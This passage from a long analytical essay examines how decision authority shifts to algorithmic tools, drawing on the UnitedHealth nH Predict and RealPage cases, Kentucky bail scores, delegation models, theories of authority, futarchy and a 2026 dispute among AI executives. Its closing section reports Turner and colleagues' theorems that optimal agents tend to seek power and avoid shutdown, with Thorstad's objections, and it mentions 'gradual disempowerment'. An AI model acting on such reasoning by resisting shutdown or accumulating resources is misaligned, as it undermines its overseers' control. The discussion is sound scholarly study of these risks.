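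If a target like this applied to each patient, it would leave coordinators almost no discretion, since 1 percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to the average across a coordinator's patients, the coordinator could keep one patient longer by discharging others sooner. Either way, the companies could let the tool shape decisions by judging employees on how closely they matched its projections, without anyone giving it the right to decide.

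UnitedHealth Group denies the complaint's whole paragraph about the 1 percent target and discipline in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It gives its own account of how the tool works in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but cannot refuse it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors. Only the doctors can refuse care, and the company says they assess each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

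According to the same memorandum, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator either approves more time or sends the case to a doctor who can end coverage. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the projection can influence when someone asks whether care should stop, although the company says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgement. The projection could therefore change which cases reach a doctor, even if the doctor decides each one independently.

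In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The case is now a dispute about formal and real authority, because the patients have to show that doctors had the right to decide but something else made the decisions in practice.

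The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) gave the plaintiffs access to much of the evidence that could settle who controlled coverage decisions. UnitedHealth has to hand over documents on whether anyone designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how naviHealth evaluated and disciplined its coordinators, what savings UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and what UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board said about the tool. It doesn't have to hand over the source code or data. This is probably the right choice, because targets and disciplinary records would show more about who had real authority than the code would. The court left open whether the company used the tool to decide coverage.

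UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict, according to a US Senate investigation cited in the court's order. The rise can't be attributed to the projections alone, because naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software. UnitedHealth also says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which provide some of this care.

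The other statistic comes from a lawsuit by two of the company's shareholders, a Swedish fund manager and Rhode Island's public pension fund. Länsförsäkringar Fondförvaltning and ERSRI's *Verified Amended Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that UnitedHealth cut off rehabilitation "in lockstep" with an algorithm's predictions and that patients who appealed won 99.7 percent of the time. If that figure is right, it is strong evidence that the denials people appealed were wrong, but weaker evidence about the rest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients who were denied coverage appealed and all 10 won. The share of wrongful denials could then be anything from 1 percent to 100 percent, because nobody reviewed the other 990. The shareholders say the company's leaders were counting on most people never appealing.

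Neither case has reached a trial. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. If the patients' allegations are true, discretion shifted from the coordinators to the managers who set the targets, because those managers made the tool's number binding.

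### Rent recommendations from RealPage

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to large American landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that it used private rent data from landlords to recommend prices to their competitors. The lawsuit is about competition, but it also describes how a recommendation can become hard to refuse.

According to the department's complaint, staff could set the software to accept recommended rents automatically. Property managers who wanted a different rent had to justify it to RealPage's pricing advisers, who could take a disagreement to the managers' superiors. RealPage replied that its customers set their own rents and were always free to reject its recommendations.

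If the department is right, the staff at individual buildings lost discretion. One of the software's developers told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that leasing agents had "too much empathy" compared with the computer. Landlords' head offices may have wanted that discretion removed, because an agent who lowers a tenant's rent reduces the landlord's income. They would then have gained control over their own employees while giving RealPage some influence over their prices. Tenants, who might have bargained with an agent, had nobody at the building with much freedom to agree to a lower rent.

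The software could also have helped to make its own recommendations look right. It learned from market rents, which partly reflected its earlier advice where many landlords followed it. A landlord who checked a recommendation against what others were charging might then have found that they matched because the others had used the same software.

In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and which does not establish whether the allegations were true. RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data to calculate rents, to train its models on private data only if it is at least 12 months old, to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. The data limits would reduce the information RealPage has about competing landlords,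 but a building's staff could still find it easier to accept a recommended rent than to argue with it.

### When people overruled the advice

Kentucky tried something similar with judges and got a very different result. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. For defendants who scored as low or moderate risk, the default became release without payment, and judges had to give a reason for deciding otherwise.

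The economist Megan Stevenson studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. If judges had followed the recommendations, about 90 percent of defendants would have been released immediately without paying bail. Judges allowed this for 29 percent at the first bail decision. The law initially changed how judges set bail, but it only slightly increased the number of people released before trial, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

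The New York simulation estimated how many fewer people courts could jail if they followed an algorithm. Stevenson's findings from Kentucky are a reason to be cautious about such projections, because judges there mostly did what they had done before, even though the law required them to use the score. The findings show that a default in the rules was not enough to move real authority away from the judges, but they don't show that the judges were right to continue as before.

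The judge in the Wisconsin bail trial followed the advice in about three-quarters of cases, but mostly because the judge would have made the same decision without it. In both places, the recommendations changed judges' decisions much less than a designer might have hoped.

Experts elsewhere often reject AI advice too. Joshi and Chakraborty's *AI in the Garbage Cans* (2025) cites several field studies in which specialists were enthusiastic about an AI system but didn't accept its recommendations. One, by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, followed radiologists in three departments of an American hospital. Only one department consistently used the AI's results in its diagnoses. The results often differed from the doctors' own judgments and came without an explanation, and the doctors didn't have time to check them.

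Joshi and Chakraborty suggest a less obvious reason. Between 2018 and 2020 they studied data scientists and managers at three large banks, through 67 formal interviews and about 600 hours of observation and informal conversation. Managers started with a business problem and looked for a solution, while data scientists started with patterns in the data and looked for a problem the patterns might solve. A recommendation could therefore be accurate but address a problem no manager had raised. The researchers based a computer model of decision-making on these observations, so the interviews support their assumption about the two groups more directly than they support the model's results.

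If the hospital board with the bed-allocation tool asks for a projection about its own waiting times, it is more likely to act on it than a manager who receives one unexpectedly. Organisations that use AI advice well may be the most exposed to a shift in authority, because their staff have learned to ask it the questions that matter to them.

### Why authority moved in some places and not others

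None of these systems had a vote, as Kazakhstan's SKAI does, and several seem to have moved more authority than SKAI has.

| Case | Who lost discretion | How | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean | Planners | Detailed projections presented as the future | The public, and whoever set the model's assumptions |
| German bank | Loan consultants | Management gave the decision to the tool | Senior management |
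| Plant-breeding company | Seed sorters, who later gained influence over logistics | Machines sorted seeds immediately | Management, then the sorters in part |
| Consumer goods firm | Recruiters, then senior managers to some extent | The tool selected candidates, and recruiters shaped its reports | Recruiters, over how managers judged candidates |
| UnitedHealth (alleged and denied) | Care coordinators | Targets tied to projected stays, with discipline | Managers who set the targets |
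| RealPage (alleged, settled without admission) | Staff at individual buildings | Automatic acceptance and reviewed justifications | Landlords' head offices and RealPage |
| Kentucky | Judges, briefly | A default that judges could override with a reason | Judges took most of it back |

Kentucky and RealPage both reportedly required people to justify departing from the software's recommendation. Property managers using RealPage gave their reasons to an adviser, who could complain to the manager's boss. Kentucky judges have no boss who can overrule a bail decision for ignoring a score, so usually nothing further happened once a judge gave a reason. A requirement to justify departures can give software more influence, as Yasseri and colleagues argued, but how much depends on who reads the justification and what they can do about it.

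People also had different incentives to follow the recommendations. Following Kentucky's meant releasing more people, and judges can be blamed for what a released person does next. Shorter nursing stays and higher rents benefited the companies that employed the staff. Employees find it harder to refuse advice that benefits the people with power over them, whatever its quality. The effects of independence and incentives are difficult to separate in these cases, because the judges were both more independent and more exposed to blame. Studying a court system whose score recommended more detention would help to distinguish them.

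Ocean shows that authority can also shift without targets or defaults. Its planners answered to an audience rather than a manager, and they lost authority because they convinced that audience too well. Mountain's planners and the seed sorters kept or rebuilt their authority because other people still needed them to explain what a result meant. Being needed for explanation protects experts' authority best where clients return and complain, so it would probably do little for a care coordinator whose patients leave after three weeks.

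Vendors gained less say over decisions than one might expect. Apart from RealPage, which allegedly had its own advisers checking on customers, the people who most clearly gained were those inside the organisation who chose the tool or decided how strictly others had to follow it. That may partly reflect where researchers and lawyers looked. Researchers studied experts and their clients, and lawyers sued companies with money, so neither group was well placed to notice a vendor whose modelling choices had narrowed what everyone considered.

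The cases also can't show how often authority shifts, because those in which it shifted are more likely to be documented. Patients sue when an insurer stops their care, so lawsuits leave out the times a coordinator ignored a recommendation. Researchers who spend years in a company tend to pick one where the technology is changing something. Kentucky's records covered the whole state, including all the judges who carried on as before, and they show the smallest lasting shift of any case in the table.

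## Does a better projected result justify handing over the decision?

Whether an organisation should hand over a decision is a separate question from whether it has done so. If the hospital board treats the projected 12 percent cut in the average wait as reason enough to let the tool allocate beds, it relies on five premises:

1. The metric captures what matters.
2. The projection is right about cause and effect.
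3. The gain survives the transfer.
4. A better result is enough to justify authority.
5. The transfer can be undone.

The board needs to be able to take back control of the decision mainly because it could be wrong about the metric, the causes or the staff's response, and may discover the mistake only after handing it to the tool.

People who favour the transfer rightly stress that keeping the managers can also do harm. If the group admits 10,000 patients a year and the projection is correct, patients wait 6,000 hours longer in total for every year that the managers keep control of the beds. With bail decisions, the equivalent harm is people being jailed needlessly, and with driving it is deaths. A doubt about the projection is therefore not enough reason to refuse the transfer unless it is large enough to outweigh that harm.

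### The metric and the causal claim

Any common metric leaves something out, so critics can always name an effect that the average wait ignores. Supporters of the transfer can reply that managers also leave things out, and that nobody can inspect how managers weigh different effects. An omitted effect, such as strain on nurses, also counts against the tool only if the tool does worse on it than the managers do.

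This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect metric. It is weaker when a tool searches for the plan with the shortest wait, because the tool will select a plan that shortens the wait slightly, however much it worsens things that aren't measured. Managers who walk the wards would probably notice if long-stay patients kept being moved. The board can check by running a trial and measuring a few things the tool doesn't target, such as how often patients change wards.

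The projection may also be wrong about the effects of the transfer, and the error would be hard to discover because the board can't observe what would have happened under the other choice. But the managers have no better evidence, since they have never shown that waits would be longer without them. If neither side can prove its case, the board has a reason to run a trial. The uncertainty is a reason to keep the managers in charge only to the extent that switching is expensive or hard to reverse.

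### Whether the gain survives the transfer

A projection can correctly predict how well an AI tool will perform but still be wrong about the result of handing it the decision, because people work differently once they no longer decide. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to an organisation that must give the final decision to either a person or an AI system. The AI in this model has no preferences of its own and, when it finds an answer, recommends whatever the organisation would like best.

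In the hospital, the board's favourite bed plan is worth B to the board and βb to the managers. The managers' favourite is worth b to them and αB to the board. The tool finds the board's favourite with probability E. The managers find out what the plans are worth with probability e, which they can raise by working harder, at a cost of g(e) to themselves. Whoever decides uses their own answer if they have one and otherwise accepts the other side's. The board can then expect

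if the managers decide: e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B
if the tool decides: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

and the managers can expect

if the managers decide: e·b + (1 − e)·E·β·b − g(e)
if the tool decides: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g(e).

Managers who have the final say can use their own answer even when the tool has one. If the tool has the final say, the managers' answer matters only when the tool has none, so they have less reason to look for one. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

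Suppose B is 100, α is 0.8, β is 0.5, b is 1 and effort costs e²/2. The managers work until a little more effort costs them as much as it brings in, which gives e = 1 − 0.5E when they decide and e = 1 − E when the tool does. Comparing the board's two payoffs, the tool should decide if

α·(1 − E)·(effort under the tool) > (α − E)·(effort under the managers).

With these numbers, that means E must be above two thirds. If E is at least as high as α, the tool should decide however hard the managers would otherwise work. (A simplified condition later in the paper does not follow from these payoffs. In this example, it would give the tool the decision at every value of E.)

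Suppose a tool finds the best plan half the time. If the managers decide, their effort is 0.75 and the board gets 72.5. An analyst who assumed the managers would work just as hard if the tool decided would project 80, a gain of 7.5. In fact, their effort would drop to 0.5 and the board would get 70, a loss of 2.5. The analyst would wrongly recommend handing the decision to the tool, despite judging its ability correctly.

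Athey and colleagues assume that everyone knows E. A hospital board usually has to get E from the vendor or the tool's own report, and either could be wrong. The table shows what happens if the board and managers both believe a figure that is too high.

| True E | E that everyone believes | Who decides | Managers' effort | Value to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Managers | 0.75 | 72.5 |
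| 0.5 | 0.5 | Tool | 0.50 | 70.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Managers | 0.65 | 76.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Tool | 0.30 | 77.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Managers | 0.65 | 69.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | Tool | 0.30 | 62.0 |

A board that believes E is 0.7 expects 77.2 from the tool and 76.5 from the managers, so it gives the tool control of the beds. If E is actually 0.5, the board gets 62, which is 10.5 less than the managers would have delivered had everyone known the true value. Only 2.5 of that loss comes from choosing the wrong decision-maker. The other 8 comes from managers working less hard because they trust the tool. If they had privately doubted the figure and worked as though E were 0.5, the board would have got 70. Had the board left the managers in charge, the same false belief would have lowered the result by only 3.

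The mistake may even look like a success. After the transfer, the managers have an answer only 30 percent of the time, so someone reading their record could conclude that the board was right to replace them. The tool's record would show the error, because the tool finds the best plan in half of cases instead of 70 percent, but only if it reports the cases where it found nothing instead of always producing a confident plan.

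Without a tool, these managers would investigate fully and the board would get 80, more than in any row of the table. A tool has to find the best plan more than 75 percent of the time to beat that. Real managers never learn everything, so the exact figure depends heavily on the simple effort cost assumed here. Still, Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may do better with a less reliable AI than it could have, or with one whose suggestions the staff dislike, because either keeps people working.

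Supporters of the transfer can answer that a good enough tool makes the managers' effort unimportant. At E = 0.9, the board gets 90.8 if the tool decides and 84.5 if the managers do. AI systems are improving quickly, so a board that refuses this year because its staff might ease off may no longer have that reason by the next contract. This answer is sound if E is that high, which the board still has to find out. Athey and colleagues offer a model and no data, so the hospital's figures are not estimates. A board can still use the model to ask whether a projection assumes that the staff will work as hard as before.

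### Expertise and the right to decide

Even if the gain is real and would last, Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that superior knowledge would not settle who should rule. He accepts that political questions have better and worse answers and that some people know the answers better than others. But he calls inferring that those people should be in charge the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a doctor knows more than the patient, but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent.

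Most people never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another justification for its authority, one that every reasonable point of view could accept. This doesn't give everyone a veto, because he disregards objections from people who, for example, think their race should rule the others. But a reasonable person can doubt that a supposed expert is one. In a debate at the online journal Cato Unbound (2006), he argued that expertise can't justify giving economists or college graduates more votes if some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups would make better decisions.

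Results still matter to Estlund. If people wanted only fairness from democracy, they could toss a coin, which is cheaper than an election and gives everyone the same influence. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must respect a verdict even when the jury got it wrong, partly because trials tend to get it right. On this view, a procedure has to be better than chance and the most accurate of those that reasonable people could accept, but it need not be the most accurate of all.

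The economist Bryan Caplan disagreed in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), arguing that "because I know best", if true, is a much better reason for giving someone authority than "because there are more of us". *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* describes a stronger reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. Even if knowledge gives nobody a right to rule, incompetence may be a reason to deny someone power over others. Patients never chose the ward managers, so a manager who allocates beds badly has no more right to decide for them than the tool does.

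Brennan's argument is the best case against leaving decisions with incompetent people, and it works where they are incompetent. But it doesn't show who should replace them, and a projection that the tool would do 12 percent better is not evidence that the managers are incompetent. *Estlund on Epistocracy* adds that people who choose less well may still get a better result if they have better options. For example, a manager who picks the second-best of five good plans can get a better result than a tool that picks the best of three poor ones.

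The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave results a much larger role. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), his answer is that authority is normally justified when people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. The directive then replaces their own weighing of those reasons, as when a driver accepts a speed limit instead of working out the safe speed on every bend.

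Raz's test applies to each person separately, so it is stricter than comparing averages. Suppose ten managers run wards of equal size that don't compete for beds. Patients wait 5.5 hours on six wards and 4.25 hours on the other four, for an average of 5 hours. If the tool made the decisions, they would wait 4.4 hours on every ward. By Raz's test, the tool could have authority over the six managers it would improve on, but not over the four who already do better. Handing over only those six wards would also reduce the average wait to 4.34 hours, which is less than the 4.4 hours if the tool ran all ten.

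Raz also allowed that deciding for oneself is sometimes more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for someone than that person would, but that wouldn't give them the right to make the choice. Critics think his account still justifies too much authority. In Stephen Darwall's example, a client would earn more by doing as a financial adviser says. The adviser still has no standing to demand obedience, and the client owes nobody an explanation for ignoring the advice. Raz could reply that the adviser only makes recommendations to someone who is free not to pursue the money. *The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses a more troubling objection from Scott Hershovitz, that Raz has no way to deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator.

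When nobody can check a projection, though, Raz's and Estlund's views lead to much the same conclusion. Raz required that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, and takes it to mean that people can form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy. On Raz's view, then, managers who can't tell whether the tool would improve on their decisions have no duty to defer to it, even if it would. Estlund would say that they can reasonably doubt its expertise. Better evidence would satisfy Raz's condition, but for Estlund it would remove only one ground for doubt.

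Estlund wrote about governments, and his objection has less force inside a hospital. The managers accepted the board's authority when they took the job, and the board already has the right to decide who allocates beds. A better result can be a good reason for the board to use that right, but it can't give the tool a right that the board never granted. Authority shifts without such a grant when a routine approval or a software default hands the decision to the tool. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar distinction. Good results help to show that people are using power for good ends, but not that they follow proper procedures or are the right people to hold it.

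Lazar considers the objection that most patients would prefer an unexplained treatment that works to an explained one that works less well. They surely would, but the patient in that example chooses the treatment, while someone whose insurer ends their nursing stay has not chosen to end it.

### A constitution built on projections

Futarchy, Robin Hanson's system of government based on his betting markets, builds something like the five-premise argument into a constitution. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes that voters elect representatives who define national welfare and oversee its measurement. Traders then bet on what welfare will be if a proposal passes and what it will be if it fails. If they expect more welfare with the proposal, the proposal becomes law. Hanson argues that democracies often fail to combine what people know, while speculative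 markets do this very well. He adds that anyone who would support a policy because a statistical study indicates it will raise GDP should be willing to take similar advice from a market.

Futarchy's defenders can answer Estlund better than the vendor of a bed tool can. Traders would have power because voters had adopted the system, not because traders know best, and voters would keep control of the metric. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so neatly. A welfare formula has to put a number on clean air or early death, and voters may not know what they think of that number until they see which policies it leads to.

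Other critics dispute the causal premise. Bets that apply only if a policy passes give conditional probabilities, not causal effects. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a market that shows a one in three chance of a nuclear attack on the United States if Hillary Clinton becomes president. The market could be accurate even if electing her has no effect on the risk, because whether Kim Jong Un stays in power affects both her chance of winning and the chance of an attack. A voter who read the price as a warning about Clinton would be mistaken. The blogger Dynomight makes the same objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*.

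Hanson calls the problem minor in the title of his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. One remedy he mentions is to use prices that depend on random decisions, since a coin toss shares no hidden causes with the outcome. This works in principle, for the same reason that randomising keeps a forecaster honest. But a government would sometimes have to pass or reject a law by lot, and voters seem unlikely to accept that for anything important.

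So far, people have used futarchy mostly to run blockchain organisations, whose members normally vote on proposals with digital tokens. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) reports great interest and some working implementations. It also warns that a handful of people may determine the form of a market and the values built into it, even if the members approve it in a routine vote. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways to make a proposal's price look good without creating value for the token holders, and concludes that such systems still need human reviewers to screen proposals. Both problems return real authority to people the market was supposed to make unnecessary, either those who write the questions or those who decide which ones traders may bet on.

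### Whether the transfer can be undone

A way back would make errors in the other premises less serious. If the board can return the beds to the managers after six months, the worst outcome is six bad months. This is a good reply to most objections, and Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, develops it further by treating delegation as a matter of degree. An organisation combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process:

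decision = d × (AI's recommendation) + (1 − d) × (reference recommendation),

where d lies between 0 and 1. If the tool would hold back 20 beds for emergencies and the managers would hold back 12, setting d at 0.25 holds back 14. The organisation raises d as evidence accumulates and lowers it when the risk grows. Dixon bases this mainly on the system's validated record and not on how confident it reports itself to be. In his simulations, adjusting d over time did best in most conditions, though a simpler rule that pulls decisions towards the reference did better when the AI was persistently poor.

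Some decisions can't be divided this way, such as whether a patient gets a bed, but the board could still vary how many wards the tool runs. It is harder to maintain the reference. Managers who expect to have less influence will put less effort into their recommendations, as they do in Athey and colleagues' model, and the hospital may stop hiring or training people to make them. Setting d back to zero would then return the decision to people who can no longer make it well.

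Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits easily because they had never stopped setting bail. The German bank would find it harder. Its loan consultants lost the lending decision in 2017, and by 2025 the bank's staff were explaining decisions they had not made for eight years. The board's contractual right to cancel is therefore weak evidence that it can take the decision back. Stronger evidence would be that managers still run some of the wards well.

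Some researchers fear a similar loss across whole societies, which CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* discusses as "gradual disempowerment". People could hand over one function after another, each for a sensible reason, and then be unable to take them back. None of the organisations described so far comes close to showing this, but the fear helps explain why an argument about delegation became a public quarrel among AI companies.

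### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that many people inside the AI company Anthropic think humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. According to her unnamed sources, some employees agree that people will do this, and in many cases should, once it is safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that when statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. They argue that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical.

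Mills also collected public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", though society would need time to adapt. He also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide less well. Other remarks she cites mostly describe possible futures, such as an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, rather than recommend them.

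Executives at rival companies had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Altman's colleague Dean Ball had given a Harvard lecture, later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on the belief that AI will sideline humans, which he thinks is widespread in the industry. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this future because they think it "inevitable", not because they think it good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes the same resignation in someone building AI at a large lab, who expected a benevolent AI to rule but said this was not his preferred outcome.

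Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but took a mixed view of letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought society might need limits on some of this, especially on AI that builds more powerful AI with little supervision.

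Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

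The public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea" that month, and all these companies sell systems that do more and more work by themselves. Amodei recommended giving up some decisions in his February remark, but that is compatible with opposing government by AI. Opinion within Anthropic is harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell how many employees the unnamed sources represent. Each executive also has a commercial reason to sound like the one who can be trusted with control.

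Self-driving cars fit the argument for handing over a decision unusually well, because crashes and injuries cover most of what matters about a trip, millions of similar trips can be compared, and passengers can choose to get in. Government has no agreed metric and no second country on which to test the alternative, and people who dislike the result can't easily opt out. Amodei and his rivals seem to agree on this much.

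Setting bail, ending a nursing stay and allocating beds fall between governing and completing tasks, the two categories Amodei distinguishes. Software could do any of them from start to finish, like the tasks on his list, but each also exercises power over someone who had no say in the matter. His distinction therefore doesn't settle who should make these decisions. His rivals' calls for human control don't settle it either, because a doctor who signs every refusal a system suggests would formally satisfy them without deciding anything.

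## Influence, persuasion, manipulation and power

A system clearly influences a doctor who signs every refusal it suggests, but it is less clear that the system, or anyone behind it, has power over the doctor. People often use "influence", "persuasion", "manipulation" and "power" interchangeably, but we need to distinguish them to say whether a persuasive projection is a form of power.

*Influence* is the broadest of the four terms and covers anything that changes what people believe, want or do. A thermometer, for example, influences what people wear. *Persuasion* is influence by reasons or evidence, which the other person can weigh and reject. *Manipulation* is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. *Power* is a capacity to change what others do, and people can have it without using it.

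Manipulation is the hardest to define. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes it as a way of getting people to do something they were not initially inclined to do, which also describes good arguments. Manipulation doesn't have to be hidden, because people can manipulate each other by openly nagging, and it doesn't always bypass reason. A politician who quotes scripture only to seem devout is relying on religious voters to reason from the quotation to his character. *Interpersonal Manipulation* notes that counterexamples have seriously weakened the theories based on hidden influence and on bypassing rationality. It also rejects a view it finds more promising, that manipulation is a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something the manipulator thinks they shouldn't.

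The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists a tactic especially relevant to advisers, which is making someone doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the adviser's. A vendor could do this to the hospital's ward managers by showing them their ten worst decisions of the year, all of them real. The managers would learn something true about themselves if those ten were typical, but if the vendor had picked them from among thousands of good decisions, it would be exploiting the managers' trust in a list of facts.

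### Power over people

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957) proposed that one person has power over another so far as the first can get the second to do what the second would not have done anyway. He measured the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act).

Suppose a student has a 1 percent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 percent chance if the professor threatens to fail him. By Dahl's measure, the professor's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98, the difference between the two probabilities. The measure doesn't depend on what the person exercising power intends. It can be negative, as when a son reliably goes swimming instead if his father asks him to mow the lawn.

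The Wisconsin bail trial came close to measuring M for an AI recommendation. The judge's agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 points, which corresponds to an M of about 0.06.

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, which suited his purpose but is too broad for deciding what to oversee. By his formula, a friend who mentions that it is raining has considerable power over whether someone takes an umbrella, even though the friend could not keep people carrying umbrellas through a dry summer. The formula compares the effects of giving advice and saying nothing. Hardt and colleagues' measure, performative power, compares the effects of different things an adviser could do, which better separates power from being a useful source of facts.

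Dahl also warned against assuming that the person who announces a decision made it. In his example, a company president always gets immediate compliance with new policies, but the head of sales proposed every one of them first. Who proposed a policy first is only a clue to who had the influence, though, because a head of sales might propose whatever he expects the president to want.

When Dahl later studied who won political disputes in New Haven, he found no single ruling group. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also keep a matter from coming up for decision. The political theorist Steven Lukes added that they can shape what others believe and want, so that no conflict arises. All three kinds of power could occur at the hospital. The vendor might win the board's vote over the managers' protests, or its tool might never list the plan that keeps long-stay patients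 with nurses who know them. Or the managers might come to think that short waits are all that makes a ward good, and stop wanting that plan.

Lukes's kind of power is the most relevant to projections and the hardest to prove. The managers may have changed their minds for good reasons. To prove otherwise, a critic has to show what the managers would have wanted without the tool, which is as hard to check as the vendor's projections.

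The philosopher Philip Pettit is concerned with power that may never be used. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes his definition of dominating power as the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that another person could make. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, theorists in this tradition hold that people who can interfere compromise others' freedom even if they never do. By this standard, even if its vendor is honest, the board isn't safe unless it has some way to catch or stop a vendor who becomes dishonest.

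*Does a Mugger Dominate?* objects that defining domination as the mere capacity to interfere is far too broad. Almost anyone could mug a passer-by, just as almost anyone could send the board a misleading chart. The worry about domination makes more sense for an adviser whom the board routinely consults and can't easily replace.

### Power as the ability to reach many goals

Researchers who worry about AI systems gaining power often mean something that involves no other person. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define it as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals, and call their measure POWER:

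POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here s is the agent's current state, R(s) is its reward for being there, and V(s) is the most reward it could collect from there onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit.

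Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its POWER would be 9/10.

Turner and colleagues proved that, under most ways of assigning rewards, a state has at least as much POWER as another if it offers a copy of all the other's options. Under certain conditions, the best choice for most goals is also to move towards the larger set of options, and so to avoid shutdown, which leaves only one. The researchers conjectured that agents making these choices would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

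The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the theorems do not show that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to be well placed to achieve its goals may have goals such as helping people or drinking green tea. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same theorem, most goals would then favour going to Dreamland. So either the danger is easy to fix, or counting states is a poor way to predict what a capable agent would do.

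His last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, regardless of what it would do if someone shuffled them. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) gives the example of someone who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these four acts would favour one of the three harmful ones, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to hurt her.

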